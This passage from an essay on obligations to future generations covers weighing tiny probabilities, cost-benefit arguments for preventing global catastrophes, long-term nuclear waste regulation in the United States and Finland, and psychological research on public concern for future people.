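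Curran's argument also leaves room for stewardship, because it applies only where people have a tiny probability of changing the future. Curran accepts that some long-term projects, such as leaving money in a trust, may be very likely to have an effect. Some environmental damage is also predictable. Strict emissions cuts, for example, would keep the sea lower in 2300. People living on low coasts then have a strong claim to that protection, and the claim doesn't depend on adding up tiny risks. Curran's view therefore limits sacrifices for small cuts in extinction risk much more than sacrifices to prevent damage that scientists can foresee.

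### Small chances of enormous benefits

Some people don't object to adding up individuals' claims but still distrust arguments that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous number. Such arguments can seem to justify almost any sacrifice if the promised benefit is large enough.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that every rule for weighing tiny chances of enormous benefits has an uncomfortable implication. Suppose someone is certain to save 1,000 people, and can swap this for a 99 per cent chance of saving 2,000. That looks like a good trade, and so does the next one, which again multiplies the chance by 0.99 and doubles the number saved. After 1,000 trades, the chance of saving anyone is about 1 in 23,000, and the number who might be saved has doubled 1,000 times. Accepting every trade is reckless, but stopping at any point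 means refusing to double the benefit in exchange for a slightly lower chance of getting it, which looks timid. The only other option is to say that each trade is an improvement but the last position is not better than the first.

One practical answer is to ignore very small probabilities, for example those below one in a million. But the result depends on how people divide up the work. A single laboratory that cuts the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million would be ignored, while a programme of 1,000 such laboratories would cut it by 1 in 100,000 and count in full. Any cut-off should therefore apply to the whole programme.

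A shorter horizon also helps, because planners who consider only a million years on Earth never have to multiply by the much larger populations that might live among the stars. And the smaller an estimated probability is, the more likely the estimate is to be mistaken, so a figure such as 10<sup>-18</sup> deserves very little trust.

### What people alive today should pay for anyway

All these limits matter less if preventing catastrophe is already worth the cost for people now alive. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that it is, using the cost-benefit method the United States government applies to road safety and pollution.

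Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using Ord's estimates for the next century, they put the risk at 10 per cent from artificial intelligence, 3 per cent from engineered pandemics and 5 per cent from nuclear war. Together these come to about 17 per cent per century, or 1.85 per cent per decade. A catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one during the next decade. That is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

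Their proposed programme includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network that checks waste water for new germs, nuclear arms agreements and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They value the benefit in four steps:

1. The cut lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
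2. The Department of Transportation's lowest value for saving a life is $7 million, which makes the total $1.27 trillion.
3. If all the benefit arrives after ten years and the government discounts it at 7 per cent a year, it is worth $646 billion today.
4. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved belong to Americans already alive, so their share is $517 billion.

The programme therefore pays for itself even if later generations are given no weight. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. If the cut is that large, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost, using the department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 per cent discount rate.

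The weakest number is the estimated cut in risk, which rests on the authors' judgement. If the programme cut the risk by 0.01 points instead of 0.1, it would fail the test even with the more generous values. The case for preventing pandemics is firmer because people have seen them happen. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 points is worth up to $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures on the authors' list would cost less than that.

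The programme also passes a test close to Curran's. It costs about $1,200 per American and is worth about $1,960 to each of them on the cautious figures. A government could therefore justify it to every citizen separately, without adding together different people's small claims, although it would still have to justify the spending to a patient who needed the same money to survive. The cost is about $40 billion a year, a little over 0.1 per cent of the country's output.

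### What longtermism adds

Shulman and Thornley think governments should not go much further than this for the sake of future generations. A government that treated the loss of all future people as overwhelmingly bad could justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, or paying scientists to stay away from any slightly risky research, but voters would remove it from office.

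They also argue that it would add little safety, because the most effective measures already pass the ordinary test and each new measure achieves less once others are in place. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance this decade that an engineered germ escapes, and a 10 per cent chance that an escaped germ ends civilisation, so the total risk is 1 per cent. Safer laboratories that halve the first chance would cut the total by half a percentage point. If a warning system has already halved the second chance, the same laboratories would cut it by only a quarter of a point.

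This is plausible, but Shulman and Thornley don't estimate how much risk would remain, and some priorities would still differ. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5 per cent, but the chance of one that permanently ruins humanity's future at only 0.1 per cent. A government that counts only living people would therefore spend more on preventing nuclear war, while a longtermist would move some of that money to reducing risks from pandemics and AI.

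Longtermism adds most to the case for projects that do little for people alive today. Shulman and Thornley's main example is refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. They think a cost-benefit analysis should include what citizens are willing to pay to uphold their moral commitments, as the analyses for some American regulations already do. If each American would pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Longtermists can try to persuade people to pay more, but Shulman and Thornley think they should not push governments beyond what citizens accept.

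Counting citizens' moral commitments matters even more for stewardship than for preventing catastrophes. The programme against catastrophes does well in ordinary cost-benefit analysis because its benefits arrive within ten years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the same analysis gives almost no reason to protect a coast or a species for people who will live 500 years from now, but citizens' moral commitments can provide one. In 1989 an American court rejected a method of assessing environmental damage because it left out the value people place on simply knowing that wild places exist.

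Relying on willingness to pay can neglect future people, because they can't vote or pay. If citizens offer nothing, the coast gets no protection, although on Floris's view the people who will live there already have a claim to that protection. A government can respect that claim by refusing to cause serious, foreseeable damage for minor gains, while letting voters decide how much to spend on extra safety.

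Suppose a country of 330 million people is considering a vaccine programme, refuges and a wetland reserve. The vaccines would cost $20 billion and spare people now alive $30 billion in losses, so the country should buy them however much or little it values the distant future. The refuges would cost $3.3 billion a year, or $10 a person, and do little for anyone alive. If each person contributes $5 a year, the country can afford half of them. The wetland would cost $1 billion a year and save species from extinction. If the money comes from a tax of about $3 a year on each person, the cost to the living is trivial compared with the loss of those species, and the government should pay. If the money could come only from cutting food aid, the government should keep the food aid instead.

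## A worked case: nuclear waste rules that run for a million years

Few governments have had to decide what they owe people living 500,000 years from now, but those with spent nuclear fuel to bury have had to do so in law, because some of the fuel stays dangerous for that long. The United States has a numerical radiation limit that applies for a million years but has no repository. Finland has built a repository and licensed it in October 2026.

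### How the American limit reached a million years

In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain, a ridge of old volcanic ash about 100 miles northwest of Las Vegas, as the only site to study for a national repository. The main danger there is water. Over many thousands of years, rain seeping through the rock would corrode the metal packages, dissolve some of the waste and carry it into the groundwater. People in the nearby Amargosa Valley could then swallow it in their well water and crops.

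In 1992 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set radiation standards for Yucca Mountain "based upon and consistent with" advice from the National Academy of Sciences. According to *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (EPA, 2008), the Academy advised in 1995 that the standards should protect people at the time of greatest risk, within the period when the geology was stable enough to support a calculation. It put this period at about a million years. The waste packages would corrode so slowly that some of the largest exposures might be several hundred thousand years away.

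EPA's 2001 rule limited the dose to 15 millirem a year, but only for 10,000 years. (A millirem is a unit of radiation dose, and the average American receives about 300 a year from natural sources.) For later times, the Department of Energy, which would run the repository, only had to calculate and publish the peak dose, and the repository could have passed no matter how high that dose was.

The State of Nevada and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued. In July 2004 a federal appeals court threw out the 10,000-year limit, because the Academy had found no scientific basis for stopping there and Congress had told EPA to follow the Academy. The million-year duty entered American law through the wording of a statute, without a ruling on what one generation owes another. Its length came from a scientific judgement about how far ahead the calculations would work.

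In 2005 EPA proposed a limit of 350 millirem a year for the period after 10,000 years. It estimated that people in Colorado receive about 700 millirem a year from natural sources and people in the Amargosa Valley about 350. Even with another 350 from the repository, a valley resident would receive no more than someone in Colorado does now. EPA also proposed to compare the limit with the median of many simulations instead of the mean. Suppose five equally likely simulations give peak doses of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 1,000 millirem. The median is 50, but the mean is 236, so the choice of statistic could decide whether a repository passes.

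Most of the people who commented on the 350-millirem limit opposed it, and in 2008 the agency settled on 100 millirem and the mean.

| | Limit for the first 10,000 years (millirem a year) | Limit from 10,000 to 1 million years | Yearly risk of fatal cancer at the later limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 rule | 15 | None | No ceiling |
| 2005 proposal | 15 | 350, using the median | About 200 in a million |
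| 2008 rule | 15 | 100, using the mean | About 58 in a million |

A dose of 15 millirem a year carries a risk of death of about 9 in a million for each year of exposure. Someone who received that dose for 70 years would have a 0.06 per cent chance of dying from it, compared with 0.4 per cent at 100 millirem a year and 1.4 per cent at 350.

Nobody has put the 2008 rule into practice. The Department of Energy applied for a licence that June, but the government stopped funding the project a few years later. The country still has no permanent place for about 95,000 tonnes of spent fuel, according to Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026).

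### Why EPA allowed a higher dose later

EPA's main reason was that uncertainty grows over time. Its staff modelled a hypothetical repository that only just met the 15-millirem limit in the year 10,000. By the time of the repository's peak dose, the gap between the low and high estimates had grown about a hundredfold. EPA concluded that it is hard to use a model to distinguish two repositories whose doses differ by so little hundreds of thousands of years ahead.

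Uncertainty is a weaker reason for a higher dose limit than it seems. It doesn't make radiation less harmful, and the mean of the simulations already accounts for it, since an even chance of 10 or 190 millirem carries the same expected risk as a certain 100. A wider range of results justifies a higher limit only if the calculations tend to overstate the dose.

The projected doses may well be too high, because modellers often fill gaps in their knowledge with pessimistic assumptions. EPA also assumes that somebody will always be living where the groundwater is most contaminated, with the diet and habits of Amargosa Valley residents today. Robert Fri, who had chaired the Academy's committee, told the Senate in 2006 that keeping this assumption while applying the 15-millirem limit for a million years risked "excessive conservatism". That is a better argument against applying the limit for so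 long than uncertainty alone.

EPA also had to decide what counts as fair between generations. The Academy had noted that a single limit for all time would fit the principle that future people should face no greater risks than people accept today, but it left the choice to society. EPA accepted an obligation to future people but found no agreement about its nature or how long it lasts. It decided that people in the next 10,000 years should get the protection that people now expect from a single waste site. Later people would be protected by the general public limit, which international bodies set at 100 millirem a year from all artificial sources apart from medicine, accidents and work.

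Critics objected that regulators normally allow any one site only a share of that total. EPA answered that the other sources near Yucca Mountain are negligible and that it couldn't guess at future ones. But a regulator might reserve part of the total for future sources precisely because nobody can know what industries will exist in the year 300,000.

In effect, the 2008 rule gives a millirem received after the year 10,000 about a seventh of the weight of one received earlier, and that weight stays the same for the rest of the million years. Lloyd argued that any plausible discounting has to level off like this, and the rule gives the distant future much more weight than a constant yearly rate would. But the step is abrupt, because a dose of 90 millirem would break the rule in the year 9,999 and satisfy it in the year 10,001. The agency considered a limit that rose gradually but found no defensible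 way to set the steps. It also thought that a repository that exceeded 15 millirem early on would almost certainly exceed 100 later, so in practice the million-year limit would usually decide whether a repository complied.

### Four principles for duties between generations

Among the ideas that EPA weighed was a set of principles that a panel of public administrators and other experts had written for the Department of Energy, which was deciding how thoroughly to clean up its old weapons sites. Economic discounting was no help to the panel, because it gives the far future almost no weight. In *Deciding for the Future* (National Academy of Public Administration, 1997), the panel proposed four principles instead:

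- Trustee: every generation has a duty to protect the interests of later ones.
- Sustainability: no generation should deprive later ones of the chance of a quality of life comparable to its own.
- Chain of obligation: each generation's main duty is to the living and the generations that come next, and concrete near-term hazards take priority over hypothetical long-term ones.
- Precaution: people should not take actions that pose a realistic threat of irreversible or catastrophic harm unless there is a compelling need to benefit present or future people.

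The panel meant people to use the four principles together, because each corrects the others. The chain of obligation leads to what the panel called a "rolling present", in which each generation passes on the skills and resources to deal with the problems it leaves, and the next reviews its decisions. The panel admitted that this approach tends to miss "time bombs", dangers that would harm later generations but not the next few, so it relied on precaution to address them. Its example was a tank of radioactive waste that exploded near Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 1957, forcing about 10,000 people to leave their homes. The panel wanted decision makers to give extra weight to the chance of such an accident in the far future, even if storing liquid waste near the surface were much cheaper than burying it as a solid.

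Suppose that, under a rolling present, the waste stays in containers on the surface, where it is safe only while somebody looks after it. If each generation has a 99 per cent chance of maintaining them, the chance that all 400 generations in the next 10,000 years do so is about 2 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per generation, it is 67 per cent. Burial makes sense largely because it needs no caretakers once workers have sealed the tunnels.

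The principles are harder to apply where they conflict. The panel did not say how compelling a need must be to outweigh a catastrophe. The chain of obligation also pairs "near-term" with "concrete" and "long-term" with "hypothetical", but hazards often don't fit these pairings. Rising seas are a distant but well-understood hazard, whereas an engineered pandemic could come within years and nobody can say how likely it is. A planner who follows the principle has to decide whether nearness or certainty matters more, and the arguments against pure time preference make certainty easier to defend.

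### Can strict limits do more harm than good?

Three American nuclear engineers, Per Peterson, William Kastenberg and Michael Corradini, argued in their 2006 essay *Nuclear Waste and the Distant Future* that strict far-future limits can sacrifice more welfare now than they protect later. The numbers in the 2008 rule allow a rough test of this claim.

If 1,000 people live above the contaminated groundwater and all receive the maximum allowed dose, tightening the later limit from 100 to 15 millirem would prevent one death about every 20 years, or about 48,000 by the end of the million years. This estimate is far too high, because the limit applies to the most exposed people and the dose would be near its peak for only part of the time. If the average resident receives a tenth of the limit and the dose stays high for 100,000 years, the tighter limit prevents about 490 deaths.

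If meeting the tighter limit cost an extra $1 billion, spending that money on malaria nets instead would save 250,000 lives. By that comparison the three engineers are right by a wide margin, even with the higher estimate of deaths. But the money would probably not go to malaria nets, because American electricity customers have been paying for waste disposal through their bills. The tighter limit does well compared with other American safety spending. At the Department of Transportation's lowest value of $7 million a life, preventing 490 deaths is worth $3.4 billion if later lives count as much as present ones.

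Their objection would be stronger if a strict limit kept people burning coal. Suppose air pollution from one coal plant kills 50 people a year. If a limit on waste delays the reactor that would replace the plant by ten years, 500 people die, about as many as the tighter limit would save over 100,000 years. The extra carbon dioxide also does lasting harm.

It is doubtful that strict limits have this effect. American reactors have kept running for decades without a repository, and their waste exists whatever limit applies. Finland's 2001 guidelines, which EPA describes, set a limit of 10 millirem a year for at least several thousand years. That is stricter than either American figure, and Finland still went on to build its repository.

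### Finland's repository

The Finnish repository, Onkalo, lies about 430 metres down in 1.9-billion-year-old bedrock on the island of Olkiluoto. Posiva, the company that built it, belongs to the two utilities that own Finland's nuclear plants. Its workers will enclose the spent fuel in several barriers, each there in case another fails. They will seal the fuel in iron-and-copper canisters, surround each canister with clay that swells when wet, fill the tunnels with more clay and close them.

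Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, approved the repository's safety on 4 August 2026. Its staff had reviewed the operating period and how the repository and its surroundings might change over at least 100,000 years and up to a million, according to World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository*. The government had wanted STUK's opinion by the end of 2023, but the review took more than two and a half years longer. Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026) reports that the regulator and its outside experts have spent more than 250 person-years on the project since 2000.

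Later that month Posiva drilled the first hole that will hold a canister. The hole is 8.4 metres deep and 1.75 metres wide, and it took about ten hours to drill, according to Nuclear News' *Posiva begins drilling disposal holes at Finland's Onkalo repository* (2026). The centre of each hole may deviate no more than 25 millimetres from the vertical along its whole length.

The Finnish government granted the operating licence on 22 October 2026, the first anywhere for a spent fuel repository. It allows Posiva to bury up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters. But no canister can go underground until STUK makes a final inspection, and Posiva has given no start date, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). The licence runs to the end of 2070, and Posiva expects to keep burying fuel until the 2120s. Posiva must give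 STUK an updated long-term safety justification within ten years.

For the first several thousand years, the Finnish guidelines of 2001 limit the dose people receive, which depends on where they live and what they eat and drink. After that, the guidelines limit how much radioactivity escapes from the repository, which depends only on rock, clay and metal. The EPA used a dose limit for the full million years, so it had to assume that people would go on living much as they do now. The Finnish approach is better suited to very long periods because it doesn't require predicting how people will live.

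### How the experts think about the far future

The American anthropologist Vincent Ialenti did fieldwork among Finland's nuclear waste experts between 2012 and 2014 and described it in *Deep Time Reckoning* (2020). The experts were preparing Posiva's safety case, a large collection of models, measurements and arguments about how the repository could behave.

They based much of their reasoning on analogues, which are things that have already been through conditions like those the repository will face. They looked at Greenland's ice sheet to think about the one that may cover Finland again. Lappajärvi, a Finnish lake in a crater more than 70 million years old, gave them evidence of how slowly the local bedrock wears away. Researchers can use analogues to rule out some fears and identify others that deserve a calculation, but not to predict what will happen at Olkiluoto.

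The experts also modeled the future in linked parts. They fed results from a climate model into a groundwater model, and other specialists used those results to work out how the clay and the canisters would hold up. They built several scenarios this way and didn't treat any of them as a prediction. Using several scenarios matters for the next ice age because estimates of its start vary widely and the repository has to be safe whichever is right.

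No analogue shows what people will do. Someone might drill into a repository by accident long after everybody has forgotten it. For Yucca Mountain, EPA requires the Department of Energy to assume that a drill goes through the repository and to show that the resulting dose stays within the limits. EPA does not try to forecast whether this will happen.

Ialenti found that the project's weak point was much closer in time than the 100,000 years it plans for, because essential knowledge can be lost within a decade. A leading expert, whom he calls Seppo, had died and taken much of his knowledge with him, and colleagues still wondered what he would have said about their problems. Posiva will need several more generations of staff before it closes the tunnels, and its licence requires it to preserve the essential data for the state, which then takes over responsibility for the fuel.

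### What carries over to carbon and extinction

Nuclear waste is a known hazard because physicists have measured how fast each radioactive substance decays and engineers know what is in each canister. Carbon dioxide is similar enough that the Academy's 1995 advice to judge a harm at its peak, not at a convenient earlier date, applies to it too. The sea will keep rising for thousands of years, so a government that assesses sea level only to 2100 repeats the mistake of the 2001 rule. Human extinction is different because nobody can calculate the chance of an engineered pandemic from measured rates, so a legal limit on extinction risk would be as hard to check as Tonn's threshold.

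Nuclear waste rules also specify who pays. In Finland the utilities are responsible for Posiva's finances, as Demokraatti's *Posivalle vihreää valoa* (2026) notes. The national waste fund held €3.0 billion at the end of 2025 to cover the remaining costs, including demolition of the existing plants, according to a ministry figure reported by OKdiario. Carbon emitters could be made to pay in the same way, but the cost would be far higher. American reactor owners used to pay a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour towards disposal. A coal plant emits about a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, and removing it at $200 a tonne would cost 20 cents, 200 times as much. Money alone is not enough, since the American fund holds more than $40 billion and the country still has no repository.

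The amount of nuclear waste is also small enough to contain. Posiva is allowed to bury fuel containing up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium. Billions of engines, boilers and furnaces around the world emit that weight of carbon dioxide about every five seconds. Some carbon can be stored underground, but for most of it, the closest equivalent to sealing waste in canisters is leaving fossil fuel in the ground.

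Species are even harder to protect this way, because nobody can seal them up and leave them untended. Suppose a mining company wants to dig on the only site where a plant species grows, and a government makes it set aside land nearby and pay $50 million into a fund. At a return of 2 per cent after inflation, the fund could spend $1 million a year on wardens indefinitely. This copies the Finnish idea of making the polluter pay in advance, but the plant survives only if every later government leaves the land and the money alone. Under the precautionary principle, the government would therefore first ask whether the company could mine somewhere else.

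## Getting people to act for a future they will not see

Most projects for the far future depend on people who will never see the results. A voter may accept that someone born in the year 500,000 counts as much as a neighbour and still vote against a tax that would protect that person. People who are not yet born cannot vote or complain, and those who pay the tax will be dead long before anyone could thank them. Psychologists have asked many thousands of people how much they care about future generations, but they know much less about what people will give up for those generations.

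### How far people say their concern reaches

*Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations* (Law, Young and Syropoulos, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 American adults in two groups of about 500. The first group rated how much moral concern the present generation and each of the next 50 deserved, counting a generation as 25 years. On average, their concern fell to zero after 28 generations, or about 700 years. The second group guessed when other Americans' concern would run out, and their average guess was 21 generations. The first group also thought that elected officials should consider 16 future generations when making laws, while the second group guessed that other Americans would say 13.

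The average of 28 is hard to interpret because the list stopped at 50 generations, or 1,250 years, so nobody could express concern for anyone later. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 21 generations, close to the maximum of about 25 possible with that average, so many people must have answered near one end of the list or the other. Law and colleagues cite earlier work in which roughly 20 per cent of Americans showed very high concern that did not weaken with distance. If a fifth of people really care about all 40,000 generations of the next million years, they alone would raise the average to 8,000.

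In eight studies with 6,464 participants, Law, Gittle and colleagues (2025) found that Americans in both parties widely support institutions to represent or protect future generations, but greatly underestimate how many others do. This matters because people who think their view is unusual are less likely to speak up for it. Correcting the mistake raised participants' own support. This is a simple way to build support, though it works only where most people already agree.

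Another questionnaire, the Longtermism Beliefs Scale, asks people to rate seven statements from 0 to 100, for instance that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. They rate each statement separately for 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 years ahead. Researchers class people as longtermists if they score 75 or more for both near and distant dates, as about a quarter of Americans in these samples do. But Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024), in *Caring for present and future generations alike*, point out that the statements never mention giving up welfare now for welfare later, and that fewer people might score highly if they did.

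The same researchers found that people with high scores also show more concern than others for strangers alive today, which counts against the worry that longtermists care about the future at the expense of the present. However, *Future Generations Hold the Lowest Moral Standing*, a 2026 paper covering 15 studies, reports that future generations consistently receive less moral concern than marginalised groups of people, animals and plants alive now. The two results are compatible, because someone can include people 700 years away in their moral circle and still care about them less than about anyone else in it.

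### How the question changes the answer

Europeans look even more generous than Americans when the question is easy to agree with. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2024), in *Responsibility to future generations*, reanalysed surveys of 109,513 people in 34 European countries from 2009 to 2011. In every country except Latvia, where the figure was 48 per cent, most people agreed that reforms should benefit future generations "even if that means making some sacrifices now". The question did not specify the sacrifice or who would make it. Other European surveys asked people why they wanted to protect the environment, either as an open question or with a list of reasons to choose from. The share who gave future generations as a reason ranged from 25 to 79 per cent.

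Maureen Cropper and two colleagues asked people to choose between programmes that would save lives now and programmes that would save more lives later. The typical answers implied that one life saved today was worth about 45 lives saved in 100 years, a discount rate of 3.9 per cent a year. In *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference* (2003), the psychologist Shane Frederick found that this result depended heavily on the wording. When he simply asked people how bad a death next year is compared with a death in 100 years, many judged the two equally bad.

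Someone who chooses to save lives now rather than later may expect better medicine to save the later people anyway, or may doubt that the programme will still be running in a century. Neither of these empirical beliefs shows that the person thinks later lives matter less. Similarly, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) note that people feel less responsible for others who live further away in time, but that those others are also hypothetical strangers whose needs are hard to predict. A discount rate taken from a survey may therefore measure doubt about the future more than indifference to it, so it is poor evidence in the ethical dispute over pure time preference.

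### From feeling responsible to giving money

Several experiments have tried to increase people's sense of responsibility and then checked whether they gave more. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024), in *The case for longtermism*, assigned 2,135 people to one of four short exercises or to a group that did none. Participants then said how much of a possible $10 bonus they would give to the charity Trees for the Future. The 2024 study that reanalysed the European surveys also tested five exercises on 3,175 Americans, using the same charity.

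The table shows the size of each effect as *d*, the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation. If *d* is 0.63, a random person who did the exercise will score higher than a random person who did not about 67 per cent of the time. If *d* is 0.14, the figure is 54 per cent, and 50 per cent would mean no effect.

| Exercise | Effect on felt responsibility (*d*) | Effect on donations (*d*) |
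|---|---|---|
| **2,135 people** | | |
| Decide whether to pick up broken glass on a trail | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Write a speech as head of a committee for future generations | 0.45 | No clear effect |
| Write a letter from the year 2500 to the present | 0.39 | No clear effect |
| Think of solutions to problems that will be worse by 2500 | 0.30 | No clear effect |
| **3,175 people** | | |
| Write to someone who will be 28 in 2050 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
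| Write about sacrifices that past generations made | 0.22 | 0.05, could be chance |
| Write about the legacy you want to leave | 0.21 | 0.09, could be chance |
| Watch a one-minute video about the Grand Canyon | 0.15 | 0.08, could be chance |
| Read 385 words of *What We Owe The Future* | 0.14 | 0.05, could be chance |

All nine exercises made people feel more responsible, but only two clearly raised donations, and those two results are fragile. If none of the exercises affected donations, chance alone would still produce at least one result as strong as the broken glass exercise's in about 11 per cent of such experiments, and one as strong as the letter's in about 6 per cent. The letter group also ended with 478 people, against 552 in the group that wrote about their daily routine. Some people who disliked writing the letter may have quit, leaving a more willing group.

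The sums were also tiny. People who wrote the letter offered an average of $3.80 of the $10, 49 cents more than the comparison group. But only one participant in the experiment would receive the bonus, so the extra 49 cents had an expected cost of less than a fiftieth of a cent per letter writer.

Arguments may do a little more than exercises. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024), in *Longtermist Education Interventions Increase Concern for and Action to Protect Future Generations*, showed some people ten minutes of a lecture by MacAskill and had others read pages from his book. In one experiment, both groups gave more of a possible $10 to a charity that works on the long-term future (*d* of about 0.2). In another, the lecture had no clear effect on stated support for legal reforms to protect people living 100 years from now. It increased support for reforms to protect people living 1,000 years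 and a million years from now by almost the same amount, so participants hardly distinguished between those two horizons.

Exercises meant to encourage action work less well when acting takes effort. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised support for climate policy by 2.6 points on a 100-point scale, more than any other exercise. Participants could then do up to eight pages of a tedious number-checking task, and a real tree was planted for each page they completed. None of the exercises increased the number of trees, and the letter seems to have reduced it. The exercises that reduced planting were also the longest, so people may have been tired or short of time.

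Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, got better results from a more personal letter. They tested 17 exercises on 7,624 American adults, and one group wrote to a child they were close to, who would read the letter as an adult. This group planned to do more about the climate and was more willing to share climate news and petitions. But the researchers measured plans rather than actions, and the other experiments suggest that the difference matters a good deal.

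These experiments can show which short exercise works best on paid volunteers within the same half hour, but not whether the feeling lasts until the next election or whether someone who gives up 50 cents would accept a carbon tax of $500 a year. Online samples can match a country's mix of age, sex and politics, but they still consist of people who sign up for surveys. The results therefore don't show that a better letter could persuade people to fund a million years of stewardship.

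### When a vote binds everyone

People can also act for the future through rules, which do not require everyone to be generous. Hauser, Rand and colleagues tested this with a game in *Cooperating with the future* (2014). Five players share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20. If they take a total of 50 or fewer, the pool refills for another five players, who represent the next generation. If they take more, every later group gets nothing. After each round there is an 80 per cent chance that another generation follows.

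When each player chose alone, 68 per cent took a fair share of 10 units or fewer, yet the pool survived the first generation in only 4 of the 18 games that went on to a second. No pools were left by the fourth generation. The researchers then had each group vote, and every player received the median of the five votes. All 20 pools survived to the end of their games.

A simple calculation shows why the vote made such a difference. Suppose players who cooperate take 10 units and the others take 20. Without a vote, a single greedy player pushes the total over 50. If 68 per cent of players cooperate, the chance that all five do is about 15 per cent. With a vote, only three of the five need to cooperate, and the chance of that is 81 per cent. The vote therefore protects the pool well even if nobody becomes more generous. In the experiment, 88 per cent of players voted for a fair share, perhaps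 because they no longer feared that others would cheat, and that raises the chance to 99 per cent.

The rule has to bind everyone. When only three of the five players voted and were bound by the result, while the other two could take what they liked, most pools collapsed. Hauser and colleagues used the players' decisions to simulate 15 generations. With the partial vote, 1.5 per cent of pools survived, compared with 84 per cent with the full one. They liken the partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that set binding targets for only some countries.

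The limits of real resources are rarely known. In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) ran a similar game with 415 online workers and told some of them only that the limit lay between 30 and 50 units. Voting still protected the pool. Each unit was worth 5 cents, so a player who took a fair share of 8 units instead of 20 gave up 60 cents.

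The game makes the problem easier in other ways too. Its next generation is made up of people much like the players, and they will arrive soon if they arrive at all. Voters choose one amount that everyone takes, whereas a real fishing limit burdens a fishing village far more than a city. Outside the game, most voters elect representatives instead of choosing quotas themselves, and Balmford and colleagues cite research in which elected representatives made cooperation worse.

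Even the full vote, like storing nuclear waste on the surface, works only if every generation does its part. If 84 per cent of pools survive 15 generations and losses continue at the same rate, about 1 per cent will survive 400.

### Reasons closer to home

Other reasons may move people more than large numbers of distant lives do. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler proposed one in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). He asks readers to imagine living a normal lifespan while knowing that an asteroid will destroy Earth 30 days after they die. Most people would find this devastating, and much of what they do would seem pointless, even though their own lives would be no shorter. A scientist might give up searching for a cancer treatment that would take 50 years to find. Scheffler also considers a world in which nobody can have children, an idea he takes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*.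 He concludes that much of what we value in our own lives depends on other people living after us.

Scheffler's argument does not depend on tiny probabilities or figures like 10<sup>14</sup>, and it appeals to people who hold a person-affecting view, because it concerns what extinction would do to the living. However, it rests on a guess about how people would react, and the reaction probably weakens the further off extinction is. Few people feel that their work is pointless because plants will die out in 1.8 billion years, and a cancer researcher would probably carry on if humanity were certain to end in 10,000 years. The argument gives people a strong reason to care about the next few generations. Beyond that, it relies on each generation needing successors for the same reason, and so looking after the next.

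In *Authenticity, Meaning, and Alienation*, a chapter of the 2025 volume on longtermism, Stefan Riedener argues that people have reason to care less about the far future than about their contemporaries, because caring equally would make our lives less authentic and less meaningful. If a father divided his concern equally among his daughter and 10<sup>14</sup> future strangers, she would receive almost none of it, and he might come to see her as a distraction.

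Riedener's argument is persuasive about what people should feel but less relevant to what a government should do. An official today can enforce a limit on radioactive leaks in the year 500,000 without feeling anything for the people who will live nearby. Riedener's view is also more compatible with Scheffler's than it first appears. Lives have meaning partly because others will come after us and partly because we care most about the people around us, so it makes sense to leave much of the protection of distant people to rules.

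National loyalty is another possible motive. In *Temporal Distance Reduces Ingroup Favoritism*, which they summarise in the EA Forum's *Summary thread*, Stefan Schubert and three colleagues asked Americans to choose between a charity that helps compatriots and one that helps whoever needs it most, in any country. The later the beneficiaries would live, the more people chose the global charity. The effect was weaker but remained when the researchers told some participants to assume that the United States would still exist in 500 years. Distance in time also weakened people's preference for their local community and their own descendants.

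But *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* reports two studies, one with 1,781 participants and a national divide between Japan and China, in which group loyalty made people more willing to sacrifice. People made more sustainable choices when they thought future members of their own group would benefit, and more selfish ones when they thought members of the other group would. Schubert and his colleagues asked whom people would help, whereas participants in this game had to decide whether to give anything up. An appeal to "our grandchildren" may therefore work partly because it is limited to our own group, and it may lose force over the centuries as the distinction between our people and theirs fades.

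Appeals to future generations may also divide voters less than appeals about the climate. Good Good Good's *New study* (2026), an article by two of the researchers who ran the 1,000-person survey, describes concern for future people as much less politicised than climate policy. In the American samples from the 2024 study with the letter to 2050, conservatives still felt somewhat less responsible for future generations than liberals did. The correlation between conservatism and feeling responsible was −0.21 for future generations and −0.45 for reducing climate change, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. Someone who wants to protect a coast may therefore win more votes by talking about the people who will live there than about emissions.

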